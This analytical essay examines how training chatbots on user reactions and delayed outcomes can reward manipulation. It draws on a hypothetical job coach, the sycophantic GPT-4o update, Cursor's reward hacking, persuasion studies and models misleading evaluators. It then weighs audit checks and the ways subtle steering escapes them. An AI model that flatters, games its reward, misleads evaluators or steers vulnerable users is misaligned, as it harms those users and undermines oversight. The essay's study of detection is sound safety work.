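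The argument is more convincing for failures that users recognise and the reward reflects. Programmers often find out quickly whether code works, and they delete it if it doesn't. Jackson and colleagues add the condition that the reward must capture what users want. That condition fails in the job coach example, because the anxious man who accepts the first offer doesn't report a problem, and his yes on the survey raises the reward.

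*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people ask a model depends on the replies they have already had. A model can therefore raise its average score by leading users to send requests it handles well, without getting better at any particular request. If Composer kept failing at large tasks, for example, programmers might start giving it only small ones, and more of its edits would survive. Leaving out the early days of a live test can make this distortion larger. But a test needs to give people time to adapt, because they may not immediately discover what a better model can do.

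Cursor expects users to give feedback less often as Composer takes on longer tasks, but expects the feedback to be clearer because users will be judging finished work. That would make its training more outcome-based. Even when feedback arrives within an hour, Cursor needs large batches of data because the feedback is noisy.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

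The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed. Neither account reports a test of the ratings on their own, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

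Ratings of another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, suggest that real users' feedback can push models toward harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall average, for every type of potential harm they rated. These ratings came from real people, whereas Williams and colleagues had to make their simulated users favor harmful replies. However, the comparison doesn't show that people approved because of the harmful parts of the replies, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

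Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If people rate flattery highly, training on ratings encourages flattery, and the flattery then appears as an improvement in a live test that also uses ratings.

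The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This quick response somewhat supports Cursor's claim that real use exposes bad behaviour. But the update had conspicuously changed the default behaviour that everyone saw, and OpenAI's accounts don't describe a search for harm to particular groups. If only 2% of ChatGPT's users had received manipulative replies, that would have been 10 million people a week, but the other 98% would have had no reason to report a problem.

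In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change should discourage replies that people later regret, but it may not help people whose standards the chatbot has changed, as in the earlier example of Alice's diet.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Participants in the political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave informed consent, and reviewers at Oxford, MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute approved the research. At each turn, the reward model described earlier, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, picked the most promising of at least 12 replies.

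With Llama models that the team had trained for ordinary conversation, using a reward model to select replies raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the reward model changed its weights, the internal numbers that determine what a model does, but not the chatbots' weights. The study therefore shows that selecting replies for their effect on people can make them more persuasive and less accurate, but it doesn't show a chatbot learning to manipulate.

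Selection is limited by what the chatbot already writes. If a chatbot uses a trick in 0.1% of replies, the trick appears at least once among 12 candidates only about 1.2% of the time. Training can make the trick much more common. If a developer trained the chatbot to copy the selected replies, and the reward model always chose the trick when it appeared, the rate would be about 1.2% after one round, 13% after two and 82% after three. Nobody in this study ran repeated rounds of training like this, so the 2.32 points may understate what training on the same reward would achieve.

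In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues did change the chatbots' weights, by training them to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.26 points, which was not significant. It also increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, whereas selecting for predicted success reduced accuracy.

The false claims may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, inaccurate claims became more common but persuasion didn't significantly increase. The most persuasive chatbots made more checkable claims per conversation, and selection by the reward model added an average of 1.15 claims with the Llama models. Some of the inaccuracy may have been a by-product of saying more. If so, a developer could penalise false claims without losing much persuasion, but the rest of the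 reward would still favour whatever changed people's minds.

The study also tested whether chatbots became more persuasive when they had information about the person. In some versions, the training data included the person's existing views and nine details such as age and political ideology. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and at most one point with any method. This is a reason to doubt that targeting would have a large average effect in a short political conversation, but it is weaker evidence about a small group of people who are unusually easy to lead.

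### Misleading human evaluators

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback had become better at convincing people without becoming better at their tasks. After training, people judged the models' answers to questions about stories and the computer programs they wrote. During training, the scores came from reward models, one of which had learned from people's preferences, or from automatic program tests.

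Other researchers, including one who had worked on the experiments with Williams, later examined the code. It cut the stories so short that about 88% of the story questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model had no access to the stories, so it couldn't check the answers against them. Training could therefore reward little except a convincing argument.

The critics reran one version of this experiment. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% in the original, the level of random guessing, to above 70%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The finding therefore depended on the choice of model or instructions as well as on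 the missing text.

The critics didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. But they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, which could have affected those results too.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model, because real judges often don't have time to check a long document. They said that cutting off text is common in training software, and that they had not told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

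The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human ratings teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about training with judges who can't check the facts. The rerun suggests that training can favor honest improvement when the facts are available. A job seeker who is told that second offers almost never come can't check that claim either, and may still be unable to when the survey arrives.

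### Longer experience with recommendations

Recommendation services have long trained on people's behaviour. A recent example is OneRec-V2, which recommends short videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app. It generates a three-part code that identifies a video, much as a language model generates words. It can only choose among existing videos, so it can steer viewers by what it shows them but can't invent a false claim.

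In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the team describes a reward based on how long people watch. For each video, they calculate:

q = past videos of similar length that the person watched for no longer than this one / all their past videos of similar length

If someone watches a video for 40 seconds, and they watched 80 of 100 similar videos for 40 seconds or less, the video's score q is 0.8. Videos in the top quarter of these scores get a reward of +1, videos the person marks as disliked get −1, and the rest are not used in training. Comparing each person's watch time with their own history prevents long videos and heavy viewers from dominating the reward.

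The team presents real feedback as a way to avoid reward hacking, because the system can no longer exploit mistakes in a reward model. They tested each approach live against the previous system. Training on real feedback increased time spent on the main app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. But comments rose by only 0.9% with real feedback, compared with 15.5% for the reward model. The team explains that the reward model combined several aims, while the live reward came mainly from watch time.

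Live feedback therefore removes errors in predicting how long people will watch, but people who watch for longer aren't necessarily better off. The same limit applies to Cursor's claim, because a company can record a reaction perfectly and still reward the wrong thing.

In another comparison, the team trained OneRec only on reactions to videos that older software had chosen, and comments on the main app fell by 5.0%. When they included reactions to OneRec's own choices, with about the same amount of data, comments rose by 6.4%. A system trained on people's responses to its own behaviour is more likely to learn what influences them, whether or not it helps them.

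The new system also had an effect that its reward didn't measure. In a test where it handled every request, views of new videos without a track record fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on a lighter version of it. The team found this because they tracked those views separately. The drop probably hurt people posting new videos, but the published results don't show whether any group of viewers was worse off.

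### How the cases compare with the job coach

The table compares the cases with the hypothetical job coach on the five differences between simulated training and training on real delayed outcomes.

| Case | Delay | Noise and missing results | Tracing the result to its cause | Experimentation on people | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | Soon after a message | One heart per 1,000 messages | Each heart belongs to one message | Training used a reward model, followed by a live test | No outside review described |
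| Cursor's Composer | Within an hour | Noisy, so updates need large batches | Mostly one suggested edit | Users receive new versions as often as every five hours | Cursor's own tests before each release |
| GPT-4o update | Soon after a reply | Only some users leave ratings | Each rating belongs to one reply, but several training changes overlapped | Small live test, then release to everyone | OpenAI's own checks, with none for sycophancy |
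| Political persuasion | End of a conversation averaging nine minutes | Nearly everyone reported their opinion | Several replies share one change of opinion | More than 56,000 conversations supplied training data | Three research bodies approved it |
| Story questions | Immediate | Every answer gets a score, from a judge without the story | One answer | People judged only the finished models | Story questions posed little risk to evaluators |
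| Kuaishou's videos | After each video | Watch time is available for every video | One video | The system already served a quarter of traffic | No outside review described |
| Job coach | Six months | Many users never reply | One answer follows ten conversations and much else | 10,000 people per round | Depends on the purpose and who runs it |

These cases test the effect of noisy and missing feedback much better than the effect of delay. Meta's results show that a model can learn to exploit a reaction people give to one message in a thousand, provided the company has a million examples and a reward model to estimate the missing feedback. The job coach's company would have far fewer outcomes and wait thousands of times longer for them.

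Most of these accounts also come from companies writing about their own products. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, current and former Meta employees describe AdLlama, a model they trained to write adverts. Companies can choose which failures to publish, so the known cases don't show how often live training goes wrong.

### Reward hacking, sycophancy and targeted manipulation

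Composer's broken tool calls were reward hacking that exploited how Cursor collected its data, without any attempt to influence a person. Meta's unnecessary farewells were also reward hacking, and they may have worked better on the reward model than on users.

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. Sycophancy can be manipulative when it exploits someone's need for approval, but a model can learn it without identifying anyone as vulnerable. The cheerful tone of Meta's model might have included some sycophancy, but Han and colleagues didn't report measuring whether the model agreed more often with false or harmful beliefs, so we can't tell from their results.

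Targeted manipulation requires a model to recognise the people a tactic works on and treat them differently. Williams and colleagues found this with simulated therapy patients. None of the cases with real people demonstrates it, and none of the published accounts describes a search for harm to a small group of users. The closest analyses were Meta's breakdown of its results by type of conversation and Hackenburg and colleagues' test of personalisation, but the first counted heart reactions and the second measured average changes of opinion.

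In some cases, the model also had little chance to learn to target particular people. The reward model for Wen's story questions received no information about individual evaluators, so training could reward only arguments that worked on a single judge. Kuaishou's system had a much better chance, because it receives each viewer's profile and long history and learns from that viewer's behaviour. But we can't tell from an average rise in watch time whether the system keeps a few people watching when they would rather stop.

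### Immediate reactions as a guide to later outcomes

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. When the share of hearts in a person's first day of use was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the link may not be causal, because people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

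Even if the link between hearts and returning were causal, Meta's training would be expected to have almost no effect on how many users returned. The aggressive version raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. If the first-day figure is also a share of messages, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. If half of users return, detecting so small a change would take more than a billion users per group. The team didn't report whether the version that earned more hearts kept more users.

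Kuaishou's results also show a gap between immediate and later measures. In its main one-week test, the new system increased time spent on the main app by 0.467% and on the lighter version by 0.741%. A measure of how much people returned over seven days rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%, respectively. The lighter app gained more in time spent but less in returns. That difference could be chance, since the report has no margins of error for these figures. The OneRec team acknowledges that it uses a rule to link short-term watching with long-term value and doesn't yet train the system on long-term value directly.

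The persuasion study had the longest follow-up. One month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained. The follow-up covered only conversations without the reward model, so it doesn't show whether opinion changes would last as well when replies are selected for their immediate effect.

Immediate reactions are a reasonable substitute for delayed outcomes when people can already see most of what matters, such as whether a program works. They are much less reliable for advice whose consequences arrive later or remain hidden. A flattering job coach could get more hearts without helping anyone find work. A pushy coach could annoy people and get fewer hearts, yet still raise the number who say yes in a survey six months later. If only the survey counted towards its reward, a coach could learn to push despite bad ratings during the conversations.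 Good ratings wouldn't show that outcome-based training was safe either.

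## Checks that could reveal steering in outcome-trained models

Two job coaches could each raise the share of users in suitable work from 50% to 50.4% in different ways. One could give everybody slightly better advice. The other could give no better advice but push easily led users, who make up 2% of the total, to take their first offer, raising that group's success rate by 20 percentage points. The overall rate would be the same for both coaches, so we could not use it to tell them apart, however much data we had.

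Breaking the results down by group isn't enough to tell steering from good advice, because a coach that gave anxious people especially good help could also raise the success rate of easily led users by 20 points. An auditor needs information that the reward leaves out, and five checks can supply some of it. The examples below assume that the trained coach pushes every easily led user to settle, and that each six-month round has 10,000 users, 200 of them easily led.

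### Reading the transcripts

People or language models can read what the coach told its users and mark false claims and pressure. The transcripts must come from the people the coach trained on, or from very similar people. Williams and colleagues point out that usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have those conversations.

A careful reader should spot the claim that second offers almost never come. Steering about the retraining course is harder to spot, because the coach describes the course truthfully but always mentions it last. Reading every conversation from one round would also take people more than 8,000 hours, at ten conversations per user and five minutes per conversation. A random sample of 500 users would include only about 10 who are easily led.

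A model judge can read everything, but its accuracy depends on how obvious the manipulation is. Akbulut and colleagues tested theirs on clear examples labelled by experts, where it was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the manipulative cues. On a harder set, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. People can misjudge difficult cases too, so the lower figure doesn't show how much manipulation the judge missed.

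Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose the coach pushes 200 of 10,000 users, and the judge flags 94% of them and 5% of everyone else. It then flags 188 pushed users and 490 others, so fewer than three in ten flags are correct. The auditor can still run the same judge on the untrained coach and compare the flag rates. If the untrained coach never pushes, the judge flags 5% of its users, compared with 6.8% for the trained coach. Detecting this difference takes about 2,700 users per coach, far fewer than the 245,000 needed to detect the change in the success rate. If the judge catches only 30% of milder nudges, the auditor needs about 31,000 users per coach. If it flags subtle pushing no more often than ordinary advice, the comparison can't detect the pushing with any number of users.

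Giving a judge the true facts helps it detect deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five automatic measures of deception with ratings from 20 people, who scored 60 conversations between language models. The judge had the true facts for every measure. The share of messages it labelled deceptive had a correlation of 0.672 with people's ratings. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved away from the truth had a higher correlation, at 0.788.

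Suppose a job seeker correctly believes she has a 50% chance of a second offer, but after talking to the coach she believes it is 10%. Her error has grown by 40 points, even if each sentence the coach wrote was defensible. To use this measure, the auditor has to know the true chance and think to ask about second offers. The company may not know the true chance for any particular user.

### Manipulative language and its effect on people

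Transcripts show what the coach tried, but they may be a poor measure of how much it influenced people. In Akbulut and colleagues' conversations about public policy, a model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model with the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Yet the two models' effects on people's beliefs and actions did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change toward the model's goal.

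*The Hidden Puppet Master* measured how much 1,035 people changed their beliefs after asking GPT-4o for everyday advice. The researchers scored the conversations with nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale. An auditor could use such predictions to choose which transcripts to read first, but not to reliably identify the people whom the coach had talked out of searching.

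Results with simulated users look very different. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Higher manipulation scores correlated with lower resistance from the simulated user (−0.89). But GPT-4o also judged the conversations, and each of the 65 data points was an average of 200 conversations, which hides most of the individual variation. An auditor who tested a detection method only on simulated users could therefore trust it far too much.

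A model's result on one task may also be a poor guide to its behavior on another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including sales, debates and sorting email. They measured manipulation mostly from recorded actions and known facts, so the study doesn't provide a detection rate for judges. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, each correlation is very uncertain, so the study is a good reason not to assume that results carry over, but weaker evidence that they never do.

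Zaman and colleagues also found that telling a model its performance mattered barely changed how much it manipulated, while incentives built into the task had a larger effect. Telling an ordinary coach that six-month results count therefore probably won't show a company what outcome-based training does. The company has to test the outcome-trained coach on conversations with job seekers.

### Keeping some users on the untrained coach

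The company can randomly assign some new users to the original coach and keep them on it. Comparing them with new users who get the trained coach shows the average effect of training, including effects that no reader would notice in a transcript. But if the company compares them only on the survey used as the reward, pushing users will still look like a success.

Users' actions before the final outcome are more informative. In the earlier example, pushing raised the share of easily led users who accepted an offer within a month from 40% to 80%. An auditor who can identify these users needs only about 20 of them per group to detect that change, which means 1,000 users per group overall. If the auditor can't identify them, the change appears as a rise of 0.8 percentage points among all users, and detecting it takes about 59,000 users per group.

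Good CV advice can also lead to quicker acceptances, so the auditor should count offers and refusals too. Better advice should bring people more offers. Pushing people to accept would leave the number of early offers about the same, but fewer people would turn one down and keep applying.

If the original coach already pushes some users, the comparison shows only how much training increased the pushing. The groups can also affect each other, since a job that a pushed user takes is no longer open to someone in the other group. And the company may end the comparison early, because keeping anyone on the original coach seems unfair once the trained coach has a higher success rate.

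### Measuring an outcome that never earns a reward

For this check, the company chooses a result that good advice should improve, and never uses it to train the coach or choose between versions. The company could use the earlier measure of whether a user's job matches the occupation and pay they named at the start. In that example, pushing adds 20 points to the rewarded survey but lowers this measure by 3 points.

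With 98 easily led people per group, the 95% range around that estimated 3-point loss runs from about −17 to +11 points. This rules out the 20-point improvement in matching jobs that the auditor would look for if better matches explained the survey result. Proving the 3-point loss would take about 4,300 easily led people per group, but the auditor doesn't have to prove it.

The gap could still have an innocent explanation. A user may sensibly change her mind after learning that the work she wanted is badly paid. The auditor would have to ask people why their goals changed and check whether their reasons are true, because the coach may have supplied those reasons.

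The measure also loses much of its value as a check once it becomes part of the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for giving listeners false beliefs. It scored 0.11 for false beliefs, compared with 0.49 for Meta's standard version. The model may well have become more honest, but the team used the same measure for the penalty and the test, so the score alone can't rule out that the model learned to mislead in ways the measure misses. A company that keeps picking the coach with the best job-match results would create a weaker version of the same problem.

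### Comparing matched users

An auditor can write two versions of a user who differ only in signs of vulnerability, send both to the trained coach, and compare its replies. This requires access to the coach, but no waiting and no real job seekers. Williams and colleagues used this method to expose targeting by their therapy model.

For the job coach, one version of the user might write that she can't face another rejection, and the other that she is happy to wait. If the coach advises settling in 75% of its replies to the anxious version and 20% of its replies to the patient one, about ten replies to each would usually be enough to reveal the difference.

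The auditor has to include the right cue, which could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. Changing one detail at a time in real users' records would help, but some cues may emerge only over months of conversation. If the coach pushes everyone, both versions of a record get the same advice and the check does not detect the pushing.

Different advice can also be appropriate, since someone with no savings may have good reason to accept an offer that another person should refuse. To allow for this, the auditor could ask careers advisers what they would tell each version before showing them the coach's replies.

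Matched tests are less useful for estimating how many real people the coach pushes. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative cues more often.

### Following people up after the measurement window

The company can contact users again after the rewarded survey. In the earlier example, pushing produced a 20-point gain at six months but a 10-point loss after two years. The follow-up needs a randomised comparison group so that the auditor can separate the effects of pushing from ordinary job changes.

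Detecting the 10-point difference requires about 380 easily led people per group. If the company splits its users evenly between the two coaches, it needs four rounds of users to reach that number, and those in the last round reach the two-year mark three and a half years after the first round began. The company may have replaced the coach several times by then. The result would still show whether this kind of training rewards harmful pushing, but it would come too late to help the people who took poor jobs.

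As with the first survey, missing replies and lowered standards could hide the harm. If users gave permission, payroll records could show their pay and time in the job without relying on replies. The human studies by Akbulut and colleagues and in *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured the effects of steering immediately after the conversation, so they can't show how long those effects last.

The table gives a rough judgement of how the checks would handle three kinds of steering.

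| Check | False claims to easily led users | Leaving the course until last for everyone | Lowering expectations over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Good chance | Poor chance | Poor chance |
| Untrained group | Good if the auditor can identify these users | Good, from the number who take the course | Good, from how soon people accept offers |
| Unrewarded outcome | Good if the auditor can identify these users | Good if it includes the course | Good if users stated their goals at the start |
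| Matched users | Good if the auditor finds the cue | None | Poor, unless the test covers months of conversation |
| Later follow-up | Good if enough people reply | Depends on when the course pays off | Poor if it relies on people's own judgement |

### An experiment that adds the differences one at a time

Researchers could test the effects of delay, noise, long sequences and limited exploration in a simulation. They would start with a job coach that reliably learns to push when it receives an accurate result right after a single conversation. They would then add each of the four conditions separately, and finally all of them together. The last column of the table shows how many more users training would need, estimated with the formulas from earlier sections.

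| Condition | Change from the starting set-up | Users needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each result reaches training three rounds late | About the same per update, but each cycle takes longer |
| Noise | The survey flips 10% of results and half of users don't reply | 3.1 times |
| Long sequence | One result follows three conversations, and the coach decides afresh in each whether to push | 3 times |
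| Limited exploration | The coach initially pushes in 1 of 1,000 conversations instead of 1 of 100 | 10 times |
| All four | All the changes above | About 94 times, plus the delay |

If the coach needs 20,000 users to learn to push in the starting set-up, it might need about 1.9 million with all four changes. Seeing no pushing in a run that stopped at 200,000 users would therefore be very weak evidence of protection against pushing.

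The most important comparison is with an honest tactic that is equally hard to learn. For example, pointing out a missing qualification could also add 20 points for 2% of users, and the coach could start out doing it as rarely as it pushes. If the coach learns this tactic but doesn't learn to push, the condition protects specifically against manipulation. If it learns neither, the training has simply failed.

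The researchers would need two more comparison groups. One group of coaches would train on shuffled results, to show how much pushing appears when the reward doesn't depend on behaviour. The other would train on the two-year survey, where pushing lowers the reward. Each condition would need several training runs, because noisy training gives results that vary from run to run.

A separate team would then look for pushing without knowing how the researchers had trained each coach. The simulator can replay each user with neutral advice, so the researchers would know which users the pushing had affected and could calculate what share of them the team detected. For a fair comparison, the judge in every condition should flag 5% of the untrained coach's conversations.

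The results would favour different views as follows:

- **The differences only slow learning.** Pushing and the honest tactic both reach their original levels after roughly the expected number of users.
- **The differences protect people.** The coach learns the honest tactic, but pushing stays close to its level with shuffled results.
- **Later outcomes remove the incentive.** Pushing disappears with the two-year survey but returns with the six-month one, given enough users.
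- **Steering becomes harder to notice.** The coach pushes as much as before, but the share detected falls, say from 90% to 40%.

If the combined condition needed far more than 94 times as many users, the differences would be reinforcing one another.

Earlier studies cover parts of this design. Williams and colleagues varied conversation length, Liang and colleagues varied whether simulated shoppers knew the outcome before rating, and Plesner and colleagues varied noise in programming tasks. None of the three combined all the changes.

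The experiment would still depend on how the researchers programmed simulated people to respond to pressure. A small study with volunteers could test how real people respond, at low risk. Akbulut and colleagues let participants decide whether to invest a bonus of about £1 after talking to a model, although no real investment took place. A similar study could pay out the bonus a month later and reward the model only then, which would give researchers a real delayed outcome without risking anyone's job.
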